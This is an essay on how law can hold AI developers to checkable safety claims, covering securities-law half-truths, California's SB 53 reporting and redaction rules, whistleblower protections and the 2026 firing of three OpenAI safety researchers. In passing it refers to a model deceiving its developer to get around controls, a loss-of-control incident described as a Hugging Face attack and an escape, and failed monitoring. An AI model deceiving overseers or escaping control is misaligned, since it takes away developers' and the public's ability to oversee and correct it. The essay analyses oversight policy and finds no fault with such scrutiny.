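The law seems to punish AI developers for making claims that outsiders can check. A company that promises to stop a model within 35 seconds can be shown to have broken its promise if it takes 36, while a promise of "appropriate" oversight carries little legal risk. A cautious lawyer who had read these cases might advise a developer to publish less.

US securities law gives some support to this worry. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main rule against securities fraud to sue a company for pure silence. They can sue over half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert. Under that rule, a developer that publishes nothing about a failed test may be safer than one that publishes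 a partial account.

Legislators can answer the objection by making the statement mandatory. Once a law requires developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, staying silent is also a violation. Under Section 11, investors can already sue if a company's prospectus leaves out something the rules required. A disclosure requirement also covers the companies with the most to hide, which are the least likely to volunteer evidence.

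This answer works only if the law requires enough detail. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it protects model weights, but the developer chooses the thresholds. A company could cover every subject with sentences like "We apply safeguards proportionate to the risk" and leave a court little to enforce. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason within 30 days.

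Definitions can also leave gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face attack under the second definition, but not under the first. A legislature that wanted to hear about every escape could require developers to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers.

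SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy and security allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A regulator that later becomes suspicious can therefore check what the developer left out, which readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic could not do.

The US Constitution also limits what governments can make companies say. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a Californian law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. Laws that require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts are easier to defend in court. The date of a safety test or the time needed to halt a model would probably qualify as such a fact more easily than an opinion about whether AI could end civilisation.

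Vague promises can also lose a developer sales. A hospital or a bank may refuse to buy a system without a specific security promise in the contract, and it can sue if the developer breaks that promise. Developers that sell to such customers therefore can't rely on slogans alone. The public has no contract with the developer, so it depends much more on what the law requires.

### Employees as sources of evidence

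Staff are often the first to know that a claim is false. They can tell an investigator that a test never took place, or which documents to ask for. The eight states rely partly on whistleblowers' accounts to allege that OpenAI knew about dangers in its products and did too little about them. California's complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

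Employees can be wrong, and some have grievances or see only a small part of a project. Courts test their accounts by questioning them under oath and comparing what they say with documents. A warning about future catastrophe is weaker evidence of deception than a dated message in which an engineer tells a manager that the monitoring has failed.

Confidentiality agreements can stop this evidence from becoming public. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements and released most former employees from them.

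SB 53 now protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, they may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide a way to report such concerns anonymously inside the company.

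An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" to prove that it would have done the same without the report. But the protection leaves out many people who might notice a false claim, such as a salesperson who sees customers receiving misleading test results. It also doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR among the people staff may report to.

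### The dismissals at OpenAI

That gap became more important in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI didn't say publicly what information was involved.

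The researchers disputed this in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had given him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behaviour open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

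The two accounts overlap, because an employee could break a genuine confidentiality policy while trying to give an evaluator important evidence. OpenAI has good reason to control details that could help hackers or competitors, and permission to talk to METR may not have covered every document. But a company could also enforce such a policy selectively against people whose disclosures embarrassed it.

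Investigators would need to see the policy, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who made similar disclosures. OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker if it had overlooked comparable breaches by staff who weren't raising safety concerns, and stronger if the three had sent METR material that OpenAI had expressly told them to withhold. The public has none of this evidence, and statements from the people involved can't substitute for it.

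The researchers said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe to have. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the rules on what staff may tell an evaluator and letting the evaluator confirm that staff know them. Legislators could go further and add approved evaluators to the list of people to whom employees may report.
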